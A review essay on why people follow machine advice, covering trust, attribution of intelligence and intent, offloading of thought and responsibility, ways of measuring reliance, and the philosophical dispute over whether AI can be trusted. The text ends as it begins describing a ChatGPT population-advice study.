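# Why people follow a machine's advice: trust, the attribution of intelligence and intent, and the offloading of thought and responsibility

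## Three reasons for doing what a machine says

People take advice from machines on matters such as driving routes, medical diagnoses and pension savings. The psychologists, engineers and economists who study this behaviour call it following, or reliance, which means adopting or acting on a machine's output for any reason. The reasons fall roughly into three groups. People may trust the system, they may attribute intelligence or intentions to it, or they may hand over to it the work of thinking or responsibility for the result. These reasons often occur together and all lead to the same visible act, so researchers cannot tell them apart just by counting how often people follow the advice.

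An experiment in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (Klichowski, 2020) illustrates the difficulty. Klichowski told 1,500 people about a new Facebook function that did not exist. It supposedly let users point a phone at a stranger's face and learn how many Facebook friends the stranger had and how often they posted. Klichowski then asked the participants to imagine a police officer in a room with six people, one of them a terrorist who would kill everybody within a minute. The officer had only the scan to go on, and the participants were asked whom the officer should eliminate.

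Four of the six stood out. Person A had many friends, D had few, B seldom posted and E posted very often. The task had no right answer, but C and F were clearly bad choices because they were average on both counts. Among the half of the participants who saw only the scan, almost nobody chose C or F, and the most popular choice was E, with 34%. The other half, assigned at random, also read that the AI had identified C as the terrorist. In this group, C was the most popular choice, with 35%, and E fell to 24%.

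In a follow-up, Klichowski built a humanoid robot as the adviser, gave it a police badge and a replica pistol, and programmed it to spend about ten seconds on the same data and then name C. Of the 55 people aged 19 to 22 who watched, over 85% agreed with the robot. When the researchers told them afterwards that the choice made no sense, the participants replied that the robot must have known something beyond human reach.

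The two figures do not show that a robot persuades better than a line of text, because the samples and procedures differed and nobody in the robot study judged the scan without the robot. Klichowski lists the lack of replication and the large majority of women in his sample among his study's limits. He also had no group that received the same hint from a human, so the experiment does not show whether the word "AI" made any difference.

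More useful for the present question are the reasons people gave. Klichowski asked everyone in the online experiment who had copied the AI to write down why, and he concluded from the answers that people trust AI. The nine answers he prints are more varied than that:

- Several people wrote that AI makes no mistakes, and one added that it has access to practically everything on the internet. These are beliefs about what the machine knows and how well it reasons.
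- One wrote that AI "does not lie". This is a remark about motives. The writer may have thought the machine honest, or may have thought that a machine has no aims that a lie could serve.
- Others had "counted on" AI, or thought that counting on it was wise. That could be trust. It could as easily be a sensible way to get rid of a puzzle that had no solution.
- Two people simply restated that the AI had pointed to C. An answer like this fits someone who did not care to think the matter through, and also someone who would rather not own the decision to have a man shot.

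Klichowski does not report how common each kind of reason was, and the participants wrote their reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choices. Still, the people who copied the machine described more than one state of mind.

### Trust, and the steps from judging to acting

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that was written about colleagues rather than machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to depend on it whether or not monitoring is possible. Trust therefore requires having something to lose. Klichowski's online participants risked nothing in an imaginary room, so by this definition they were expressing a high opinion of AI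 more than they were trusting it.

Mayer and colleagues argued that people judge whether someone deserves trust by their ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the trusting person accepts). Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. A junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who knows the profession thoroughly and is honest with everybody but has no particular attachment to them. Mayer and colleagues also explained how a person can appear to trust without trusting. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done, or because there is no alternative. Likewise, a clerk whose employer requires following a software system's recommendations will follow them every day, and the record will look as if the clerk trusts the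 system.

Engineers needed a definition of trust that would fit autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's often-cited 2004 review, defined it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Mayer's "willingness" is an intention in this sequence. Lee and See placed trust one step earlier, as an attitude, and reliance at the end, as behaviour, because other factors can intervene between the two. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

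Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, but psychologists can study the attitude people report without settling that dispute. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sequence most psychologists now use. A system has some actual trustworthiness, meaning features that make it deserve trust. A person's judgement of this is the system's *perceived trustworthiness*. That judgement leads to the attitude of trust, which may lead to trusting behaviour such as accepting advice or delegating a decision.

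People's trust in a system may not match its reliability, and their use of it may not match their trust. People form impressions of a system from thin cues, much as they do of strangers, so a reliable system may seem unreliable and an unreliable one reliable. Engineers have hoped that systems that can explain their outputs would be trusted more, but Everett and colleagues report that the evidence is mixed. People also report trusting a system and then don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. Others follow advice they say they trust less. In one cross-cultural study described in the review by Everett and colleagues, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after hearing from either.

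Trust also comes in two kinds. *Performance trust* is trust that a system is able and reliable. *Moral trust* is trust that it is sincere and means well, and people can have it in a machine without a conscience if they judge the machine as though it had one. A system can be very capable but deceptive, or well-meaning but wrong half the time. Which kind of trust matters more depends on the system. In a study of 20 AI systems that Everett and colleagues cite, overall trust in Google Maps correlated more closely with ratings of its performance than of its morality, while the reverse was true of autonomous killer drones. The people who told Klichowski that AI makes no mistakes were expressing performance trust, and the one who wrote that it does not lie was expressing something closer to moral trust.

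### Crediting a machine with a mind, and handing things over

*Attribution of intelligence* means crediting a system with knowledge, reasoning, memory or planning. *Attribution of intent* means crediting it with aims of its own, including aims to help or harm the user. *Attribution of experience* means crediting it with feelings or consciousness. For example, someone might follow a chatbot's suggestion for fear of disappointing it.

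An attribution is a belief about what a thing is, while trust is an attitude about what it will do for the person concerned. Most people trust a pocket calculator without thinking it intelligent, and a shopper may distrust a sales chatbot precisely because it seems extremely clever. But the two do influence each other. Intelligence is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability, and good or bad intentions are close to benevolence and integrity, so an attribution often provides the grounds for trust. When researchers find both in the same person, they are usually not independent causes of following the machine's advice.

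*Task offloading* means giving part of a mental task to a tool while staying in charge of the whole. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and so is letting a program add up the bill. Whether people offload depends on how much effort it saves and how much harm a wrong answer would do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe people as less inclined to accept AI advice uncritically when a mistake would hurt, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when it would matter little, as with guessing the mood of a tweet. Offloading can go as far as adopting the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. People may offload work to a tool they don't think highly of, simply because it is at hand and the alternative is tiresome.

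*Responsibility offloading* means letting a machine's part in a decision reduce how responsible a person feels for it, or how responsible others hold them. A person can feel free of blame and still get all of it from others. Everett and colleagues cite a simulated drone strike in which people with AI assistance felt less responsible for their decisions than people without it. This reason for following a machine has little to do with whether it is right. A person may follow advice they doubt because the machine will then be partly responsible for a bad outcome.

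*Performance framing* can alter all three of these reasons. It means presenting a task as one that has right answers and is scored for success, and it changes what a person stands to lose by being wrong.

### How researchers measure following

The simplest measure is the follow rate, or agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the machine's. It can overstate deference, since people often agree with a machine because both are right about something easy. Suppose a person answers 100 questions and would have given the machine's answer on 70 of them without help. On the other 30, the person switches to the machine's answer 6 times. The follow rate is 76%, although the person deferred in only one disagreement out of five.

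To measure the switch rate, researchers have participants answer alone, see the machine's advice, and answer again. They compute the rate in slightly different ways. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts how often people accept the AI's prediction when their first decision disagreed with it, which is the definition that best fits the question of why people defer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) takes the percentage of all trials in which the participant chose the AI's prediction as the final one, and treats this as a stricter measure of trust than agreement. If participants disagree with the AI in 30 of 100 trials and switch in 6 of them, the switch rate is 20% under the first definition and 6% under the second.

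For answers in numbers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears an estimate of 600 km, and settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 of the 200 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the person had stayed at 400 km and 1 if they had moved to 600 km.

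*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) lists some awkward properties of the ratio. Someone who moves away from the advice, to 350 km, gets a negative weight, and someone who overshoots to 650 gets 1.25. The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. With advice of 402 km, for example, a revision from 400 to 410 gives a weight of 5. When the advice equals the first answer, the ratio is undefined.

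Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 may describe a crowd of people who each split the difference, or a crowd in which half ignore the advice and half adopt it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives this warning, which goes back to earlier work on human advisers. The mean depends, too, on who is included. In the pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the mean weight was 0.51 among investors who revised their portfolio after the AI's recommendation, but 0.41 when the 77 people who changed nothing were included at zero.

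A weight of 0.4 is within the range found in studies where the advisers were typically presented as novices, experts or fellow participants. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 such datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. Of the influences examined, only this description made a distinct difference to the overall figure; age, gender and culture did not. A low weight does not prove sound judgement, because averaging two independent and well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight, which suits two estimators of similar skill. Where the machine is far better than the person, moving most of the way is correct.

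Researchers can't tell from these numbers whether a person followed advice wisely unless they also know which advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

The remaining instrument is the questionnaire. The Trust in Automation Scale, from 2000, has twelve statements, including that the system is deceptive and that the respondent is confident in it. Its single score adds together answers about honesty and competence. The sixteen-item Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores the two separately, using ratings of words such as "skilled" and "authentic". Some scales have statements that are nearly about behaviour. One includes the statement that, when unsure, the respondent believes the AI rather than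 himself.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment that measures reliance.

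A small study of pilots suggests what can intervene between trust and reliance. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators do four simulated cockpit tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. Neither the pilots' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how they used the automation. They delegated more often in tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, and accepted the system's prompts more often when their mental workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, but the result agrees with the larger review, and workload is one of the factors Lee and See expected to intervene.

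How far people follow advice also depends on their confidence in their own first answer. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people discount advice both because they are sure of themselves and because they place little trust in the adviser. Two people who trust a system equally will therefore move toward its advice by different amounts if one is more confident, and a researcher who treats the weight of advice as a measure of trust will rank the less confident person as more trusting.

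Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated AI as a weaker source of knowledge than human experts but turned to it more because it was socially easier. The interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a person can, without much discomfort, rate AI below human experts and still turn to it more.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed people's behaviour without detectably changing their trust in the machine. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with some experience of investing to rank the shares of three anonymous drug companies, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, it tied its arguments to the person's age, job, household and values, while the recommendation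 and the evidence stayed the same. Among those who got this personalised version, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who got the generic one. The personalised version also moved rankings further towards the chatbot's. The two groups did not differ detectably in performance trust, moral trust or how intelligent they thought the system was, but the personalised group reported feeling more influenced.

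Because people were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Something influenced them that the trust and intelligence scales did not capture, and it may have been the relevance of the arguments. A sample of 240 people may also have missed a small difference.

Measured trust and reliance diverge partly because of the questionnaires. A questionnaire usually covers the system in general, while people decide whether to rely on it one case at a time. Many scales also mix judgements of performance with judgements of morality. Respondents often fill them in after acting, as Klichowski's did, so the act may influence their answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that a three-item version of the Trust in Automation Scale did predict people's *intention* to rely on a system. This fits Lee and See's sequence, in which trust first affects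 intentions, and time, effort and workload then affect whether people act on them.

### Four questions that separate the causes

If neither the act nor the questionnaire identifies the cause, the alternative is to change the circumstances and see whether the person still follows. The definitions above imply a different change for each of four causes:

- Would the person still follow after seeing the system err? Someone who follows out of trust expects help, and errors weaken the expectation.
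- Would the person still follow on learning that the system serves someone else's interest? Someone who follows because the machine seems to mean well loses the reason for doing so.
- Would the person still follow if checking cost no effort? Someone who was only saving labour can now catch the bad advice.
- Would the person still follow if nobody could be blamed for the outcome? Someone who wanted a shield no longer needs one.

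These questions are harder to separate in practice. An error damages trust, and Everett and colleagues report that trust drops quickly when an algorithm fails, above all on a task that looks easy. But the same error also lowers a person's estimate of the machine's intelligence, so if people follow its advice less afterward, we can't tell which of the two changes is responsible. It is more informative when people keep following the advice. A person who still accepts it after repeated and obvious mistakes is probably not doing so out of trust. Continuing after a single mistake is weak evidence of this, since it is reasonable to keep trusting a system that is right nine times in ten. The person must also recognize the mistake. The people who watched Klichowski's robot heard that its choice was senseless and took this as a sign of superior knowledge.

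Learning about a hidden interest involves both moral trust and the attribution of intent, because people who trust a system to mean well already treat it as having intentions. It can also change the behaviour of people who attribute no intentions to the machine. They may think of the company behind it, and one of the trust questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list includes the statement that the developers are trustworthy. If people stop following the advice after learning about a hidden interest, a researcher still has to ask whose motives they suspect.

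The question about effort works only when the advice is wrong, because a person who checked good advice would still follow it. It also doesn't completely separate offloading from trust. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, a trusting person will depend on another whether or not monitoring is possible, so they may not check even when checking takes no effort. But many people trust a system because they cannot inspect it. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the automation is impractical. For these people, an effortless check removes both the need for trust and the reason for offloading.

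Taking away blame also reduces what the person can lose, and with it the vulnerability that trust requires. It reduces the reward for careful work too, which makes task offloading more tempting. Once blame is gone, a person who followed the machine to avoid blame should follow it less, while a person who followed it to save effort should follow it as much as before or more. In a group that contains both, the two changes may cancel, and the average may show no effect of removing blame.

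None of the questions in this list is specifically about the attribution of intelligence. The closest test is to keep the advice the same and change only how the adviser is described, as in the experiments behind Bailey and colleagues' datasets, which described the adviser as a novice or an expert. If people follow the advice more when the system sounds more intelligent, the difference comes from their beliefs about its ability. This test can't show whether those beliefs act directly or by first raising trust.

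## Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

Someone who says "I trust the AI" might mean that its answers usually turn out right, or that it is honest and on the user's side. Psychologists' definitions of trust allow both meanings. Many philosophers reserve the word for something closer to the belief that the other party means well, and argue that nobody can sensibly believe this about software. In their view, people only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair to hold them up. If these philosophers are right, researchers studying trust in AI have been measuring either reliance or a widespread mistaken belief that AI means well.

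### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it depends on another person's goodwill. Trusting, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". One of her examples is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. People can also rely on others' fear, as when shoppers who no longer trust strangers count on security guards to deter anyone who might poison the food on the shelves.

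Trust does not always require goodwill, since a patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes them to operate with care. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argued instead that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Jobs and social roles create such commitments, even without a spoken promise. To distrust someone is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why most people neither trust nor distrust a passing stranger to water their plants, since the stranger has no commitment to do so.

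Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down a flooded road. The driver may well shout at the phone, as people shout at a jammed door. Baier would ask whether the app betrayed the driver or simply failed, and Hawley would ask whether the app had a commitment to the driver at all.

### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Critics of trust in AI combine these ideas into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

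1. Trusting something means relying on it while taking it to have goodwill or a commitment.
2. This attitude is appropriate only towards things that can have goodwill or commitments.
3. AI systems have no feelings about their users, and nobody can hold them responsible for breaking a commitment.
4. Trust is therefore the wrong attitude to take towards AI systems, though people may reasonably rely on them.

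Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) is a well-known argument that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan considered three philosophical accounts of trust. On the rational account, to trust is to calculate that the other party will do what one needs. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan counted it as reliance rather than trust. On the affective account the trusted party must have emotions such as goodwill, and on the normative account it must be answerable for what it does. Ryan argued that AI systems fail both. He also had a practical worry that if people call a machine trustworthy, they may stop holding the people who build and use it responsible. This resembles the offloading of responsibility, but it happens through the way people describe the machine.

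Other critics are blunter. Everett and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called the idea of trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", and an earlier paper that held that "people trust people, not technology". *Caveat usor* (2023) calls these critics "trust sceptics" and describes their objection as a charge of category mistake, meaning that they think the concept of trust no more applies to machines than sleepiness applies to numbers. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to the premise that only humans can be trusted.

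That premise is stronger than the argument needs. People trust guide dogs, and a dog may have something like goodwill. The argument depends on the claim that AI systems lack goodwill and commitments. This claim is less obvious to chatbot users than it was when Ryan wrote, two years before ChatGPT, because a chatbot can write "I promise to be honest with you". Those words are poor evidence of a commitment, since the chatbot risks nothing by breaking the promise.

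The claim that people cannot trust AI could mean that such trust never occurs or that it is misplaced. The four steps above support only the second meaning. A child who trusts a doll to guard the bedroom at night really does trust it, even though the doll can't guard anything. Psychologists can therefore accept the argument and still find that trust is one reason people follow a machine's advice.

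### Trust without goodwill

One reply to the argument is that trust does not always require goodwill. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a form of trust in which a person stops asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped worrying about its strength. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists without wondering whether the listings are right. Against the view that only people can betray us, Nguyen argues that a phone can betray its owner in the way that the owner's own memory can, because both have become part of how the owner gets things done.

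The philosopher Giubilini argues that those who redefine trust so that it fits AI only change the meaning of a word. The objection has some force, because a sceptic can accept everything Nguyen says about ropes and still call it confident reliance rather than trust. But it assumes that the word had a single meaning. *Caveat usor* treats trust as a cluster of related attitudes, some of which require the trusted party to have motives or moral standing and some of which, including Nguyen's, do not. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes a similar difficulty, the "scope challenge", which is that an adequate theory has to cover the many forms that both trust and AI take.

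Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats this as a problem of conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts to make them more useful, so the question becomes which concept of trust people would do best to adopt. Viehoff points out that keeping trust for agents only also limits people's ability to *distrust* machines. If distrust requires, as Hawley holds, a belief that the other party has a commitment, and an AI system can have none, then a person who refuses to use a biased hiring program distrusts it no more than they distrust the stranger who never offered to water the plants. That seems a bad description of someone with good reason to be wary.

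Defining trust without goodwill creates a different problem for research on why people follow machines. Nguyen's climber has stopped worrying about the rope. If trust is just this unquestioning attitude, then a person who copies a chatbot's answer without scrutiny trusts the chatbot by definition, and trust is no different from cognitive surrender. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask why the person stopped questioning. The climber may have stopped checking the rope because it had held a hundred times, or just because checking was tedious.

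### Trust in the people behind the machine

Another reply is that trust does require goodwill or commitment, but the trust is in the people behind the machine, who are capable of both. A passenger who says "I trust this plane" may be trusting the airline, the mechanics and the safety inspectors. Likewise, "I trust the AI" would be shorthand for trust in the company that built it. Companies make promises and have legal duties, so Hawley's account applies to them easily.

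In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier separates interpersonal trust, the kind between friends, from the social trust that lets strangers share a road or an airport. He expects people to confuse the two by thinking of AIs as friends when they are services, and he expects the corporations that control the AIs to take advantage of the confusion. In a paper on medical AI, Starke and colleagues (2021) tie the machine more closely to its makers, arguing that human intentions show through in the system itself. *Keep Trusting* proposes using the phrase "trustworthy AI" to mark the ethical side of how people design and use a system.

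This reply describes what some users mean by trusting a machine, but not all. A person can believe a company is honest but its chatbot is unreliable, or dislike a company and still use its maps every day. Many people who consult an AI system could not name its developer. Developers also make general commitments, such as promising to test a product properly, but the user has to decide whether to believe a particular answer about, say, a drug interaction. The developers don't choose each answer and may be as surprised by it as the user is.

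Researchers can test whether users trust a machine or its makers by telling them that the same system, with the same record of accuracy, now belongs to a company they think dishonest. Users who trusted the makers should then rely on it less, while those who trusted the machine on its record have less reason to change. A drop in reliance would not prove that users had trusted the makers, though, because some might expect the new owner to alter the system and make it perform worse.

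### Trust as holding a system to a contract

Computer scientists have tried to define exactly what people trust an AI system to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) begin with a simple version of Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust between people: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. They then interpret "acting in A's best interest" as avoiding outcomes that are bad for A, so the definition no longer depends on B's motives.

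Their example is a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. The officer can trust the score only if a default would be unwelcome and the officer understands that the score could be wrong. Someone who thought an error impossible would see no risk, and so could not trust the score in this sense.

The officer expects the system to keep a *contract*, Jacovi and colleagues' word for any behaviour that the user counts on. A contract may concern accuracy, privacy, fair treatment of different groups or resistance to attack, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI as a list of useful contracts. They hold that all trust in AI is contractual, and that discussing it requires making the contract explicit. A person may count on a system to protect their data without counting on it to be right. Trust also depends on context, because a medical classifier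 may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on others.

For Jacovi and colleagues, trust in a model's correctness is less about its overall score than about being able to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is correct half the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose that among 100 loan applicants it is right about 45 of the 50 homeowners and 5 of the 50 tenants. A user who knows only the total has no reason to follow it. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, the user can follow the model on homeowners and ignore it on tenants, although the model hasn't changed.

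A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Users' trust in a system is *intrinsic* when it comes from observing how the system reasons, and *extrinsic* when it comes from observing how the system behaves, for instance in tests.

This account is much easier to use in an experiment than Baier's, but it does not answer the sceptics. Jacovi and colleagues credit the idea to Hawley and treat "commitment" and "contract" as equivalent, though they are not quite the same. For Hawley, someone has the commitment and can be blamed for breaking it, whereas a thermostat can meet its specification without having committed itself to anything. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this difference by noting that "contract" implies an obligation on the *developer*, but then the commitment again belongs to a company. A sceptic could accept the whole scheme and describe it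 as a careful theory of when to rely on a machine.

### "I trust the AI" and "I trust the moon"

The sceptics' claim that trust in AI is nonsense is partly a claim about language, which surveys can help to test. For *Trust in AI Is Not a Conceptual Confusion*, a 2026 preprint that PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Ergo*, Landes, Claessens and Everett asked people about sentences in which "I trust" was followed by different things. According to a review that Everett also co-wrote, participants found it natural and sensible to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. The reviewers take this to suggest that people think of AI as something that can have good intentions.

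The moon is a clever comparison because hardly anything is more dependable. If "trust" just meant "expect to behave regularly", people should have been happy to trust the moon. But the moon lacks more than goodwill. It gives no advice, performs no task for anyone, and its movements leave little uncertainty, so definitions of trust based on help under uncertainty exclude it too. The number five doesn't do anything at all. A contrast between AI and *useful* objects without minds, such as bridges or climbing ropes, would be better evidence for the intentions reading. Starke and colleagues cite trust in bridges and cars as ordinary usage, which suggests that people sometimes use the word without thinking of intentions.

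Some evidence that people treat machines socially does not depend on the word "trust". Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people applied social rules to computers and perceived personalities in them. In one virtual-reality study, participants shifted their moral judgements to match a group of AI avatars, just as they did with a group of humans.

How people talk is good evidence of what they assume and what their words mean, but not of what is inside the machine. People once classed whales as fish, and a survey that recorded this accurately would not have made it true. Hatherley (2025) makes a similar reply to Starke and colleagues in *Data over dialogue*: everyday usage does not entirely settle what a concept means, so talking about trust in machines does not show that machines are appropriate objects of trust. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al concedes that sceptics seem to deny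 attitudes that some people really experience, and that people trust animals and institutions, but still concludes that the word should not apply to relations between humans and AI.

The survey does count against Metzinger's charge of "nonsense". "I trust the number five" sounds absurd because nobody could suppose that a number has motives or a job to do, whereas "I trust the AI" makes sense to people. The survey doesn't refute Ryan's argument, though, because the belief that a chatbot means well can make sense and still be false.

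### What the dispute means for measuring trust

How researchers define trust determines whether they can treat it and the attribution of intent as separate causes of following a machine's advice. If trust requires goodwill, anyone who trusts a machine already credits it with a motive. Hawley's account has much the same effect, since believing that a machine has a commitment means treating it as answerable for its conduct. A researcher who finds that trust and attributed intent are correlated might report that seeing intentions in AI makes people trust it, but a goodwill definition guarantees part of that correlation. The researcher also could not vary trust while holding attributed intent at zero, because a person who sees no intent in the machine can only rely on it. A person can still see intentions in a machine and distrust it because of them.

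If trust means expecting good performance, a person can trust a machine without believing it has aims. An experimenter could then show all participants the same record, say 80 correct answers out of 100, but tell only some of them that the machine has aims.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes close to this design. Watching videos that presented chatbots as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to chatbots. A follow-up with 604 participants replicated this result and also measured how far people relied on a chatbot's answers to factual questions. The paper reports only "nuanced" effects on reliance. Attribution and reliance need not change together, and researchers could discover this only because they measured the two separately.

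Some measures implicitly combine the two kinds of trust. Jacovi and colleagues take "artificial intelligence" to mean any automation to which the user attributes intent, so every case of trust in AI that they describe includes an attribution of intent, even though their contracts don't include motives. Without this definition, their extrinsic trust, which rests on observed behaviour, could be measured without asking about minds. The trust game from economics has a similar problem. One player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and the amount sent is the measure of trust. Everett and colleagues report that researchers have put an AI in the second player's role, and caution that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A human receiver is tempted to keep the money, so sending it is a bet on that person's character. When the receiver is a program, the sender may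 be betting on a motive or just guessing how somebody wrote the code, and the amount sent doesn't distinguish between the two.

Questionnaires that score performance trust and moral trust separately largely avoid the problem. Researchers can then compare performance trust with attribution of intent as a possible rival cause, but they can't do this with moral trust, which already includes an attribution of intent. They could also apply Baier's distinction by asking participants after an error whether they feel betrayed or only disappointed, and by whom. The last question matters most, because participants who feel betrayed may feel betrayed by the company rather than the machine.

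## Taking ChatGPT's word on the population of countries

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people what sort of mind they thought ChatGPT had and measured how far they followed its advice on the populations of countries. Participants followed the advice more if they thought ChatGPT intelligent and somewhat less if they thought it had feelings. Whether they followed it because they thought it intelligent depends partly on what people mean when they say that a machine knows, decides or feels.

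### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached that question through chess. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies:

- From the *physical stance*, the player works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. With a chess computer, this would mean tracing the electricity through every circuit.
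- From the *design stance*, the player relies on knowing the program and assumes that nothing will break. People take this stance towards a typewriter when they expect its bell to ring near the margin.
- From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, and then works out the most rational move for something with that information and that goal.

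Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, from knowledge of how the programs were designed to work. He wrote that the only strategy that worked was to treat the machine like an intelligent opponent.

Dennett considered the intentional stance a practical choice that settles nothing about the machine's inner life. A chess player can say the computer has "beliefs" or an "information store" and will predict the same moves either way. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the design stance when reprogramming it, without contradiction. So someone who says that ChatGPT *thinks* Germany has more people than Colombia may be making no claim about ChatGPT's inner life.

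Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a machine will do from both its information and its goals. A chess player who knows that the computer has a record of every piece's position can't use that to predict its moves without also supposing that it is trying to win. Likewise, a person who expects a correct population figure from ChatGPT because it "knows" the figure also assumes that it is trying to give the right one. This makes it hard to credit a machine with knowledge but no aims, although the aim may be only to answer the question.

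People also keep assuming that whoever they are dealing with is rational. Dennett observed that when somebody does something unexpected, we first suppose they had not heard or did not know some fact, and only later doubt their reasoning. Klichowski's participants gave the robot's senseless choice the same benefit of the doubt.

People often still describe chatbots as wanting or deciding things even when they accept that chatbots have no inner life. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) hypothesizes that because only living bodies produced fluent, responsive conversation throughout human evolution, people still expect an agent behind it, whatever they explicitly believe.

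### Agency and experience

A player can predict the moves of Dennett's chess computer by treating it as having information and goals, without supposing that it feels anything. The public seems to make a similar distinction. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet and the respondent. In most of the surveys, respondents compared the characters two at a time on one mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain.

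Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings of 18 capacities. *Experience* covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. *Agency* covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

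Agency and experience were related to different moral judgements. Respondents thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). They said it would be more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85).

Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%, which is perhaps unsurprising because the characters ranged from a dead woman to an adult man. A pattern found by comparing such different characters might not describe how people disagree about a single machine, so Colombatto and colleagues had to look for it again in people's opinions of ChatGPT. Gray and colleagues' definition of agency also includes both memory and planning, so it combines what a thing knows with what it is trying to do.

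### Forty questions, with advice from "ChatGPT"

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues recruited 500 American adults, matched to the census by age and gender, and kept 410 for the analysis. Most of those they dropped had failed occasional memory checks on what ChatGPT had just advised, so the remaining participants had been reading the advice.

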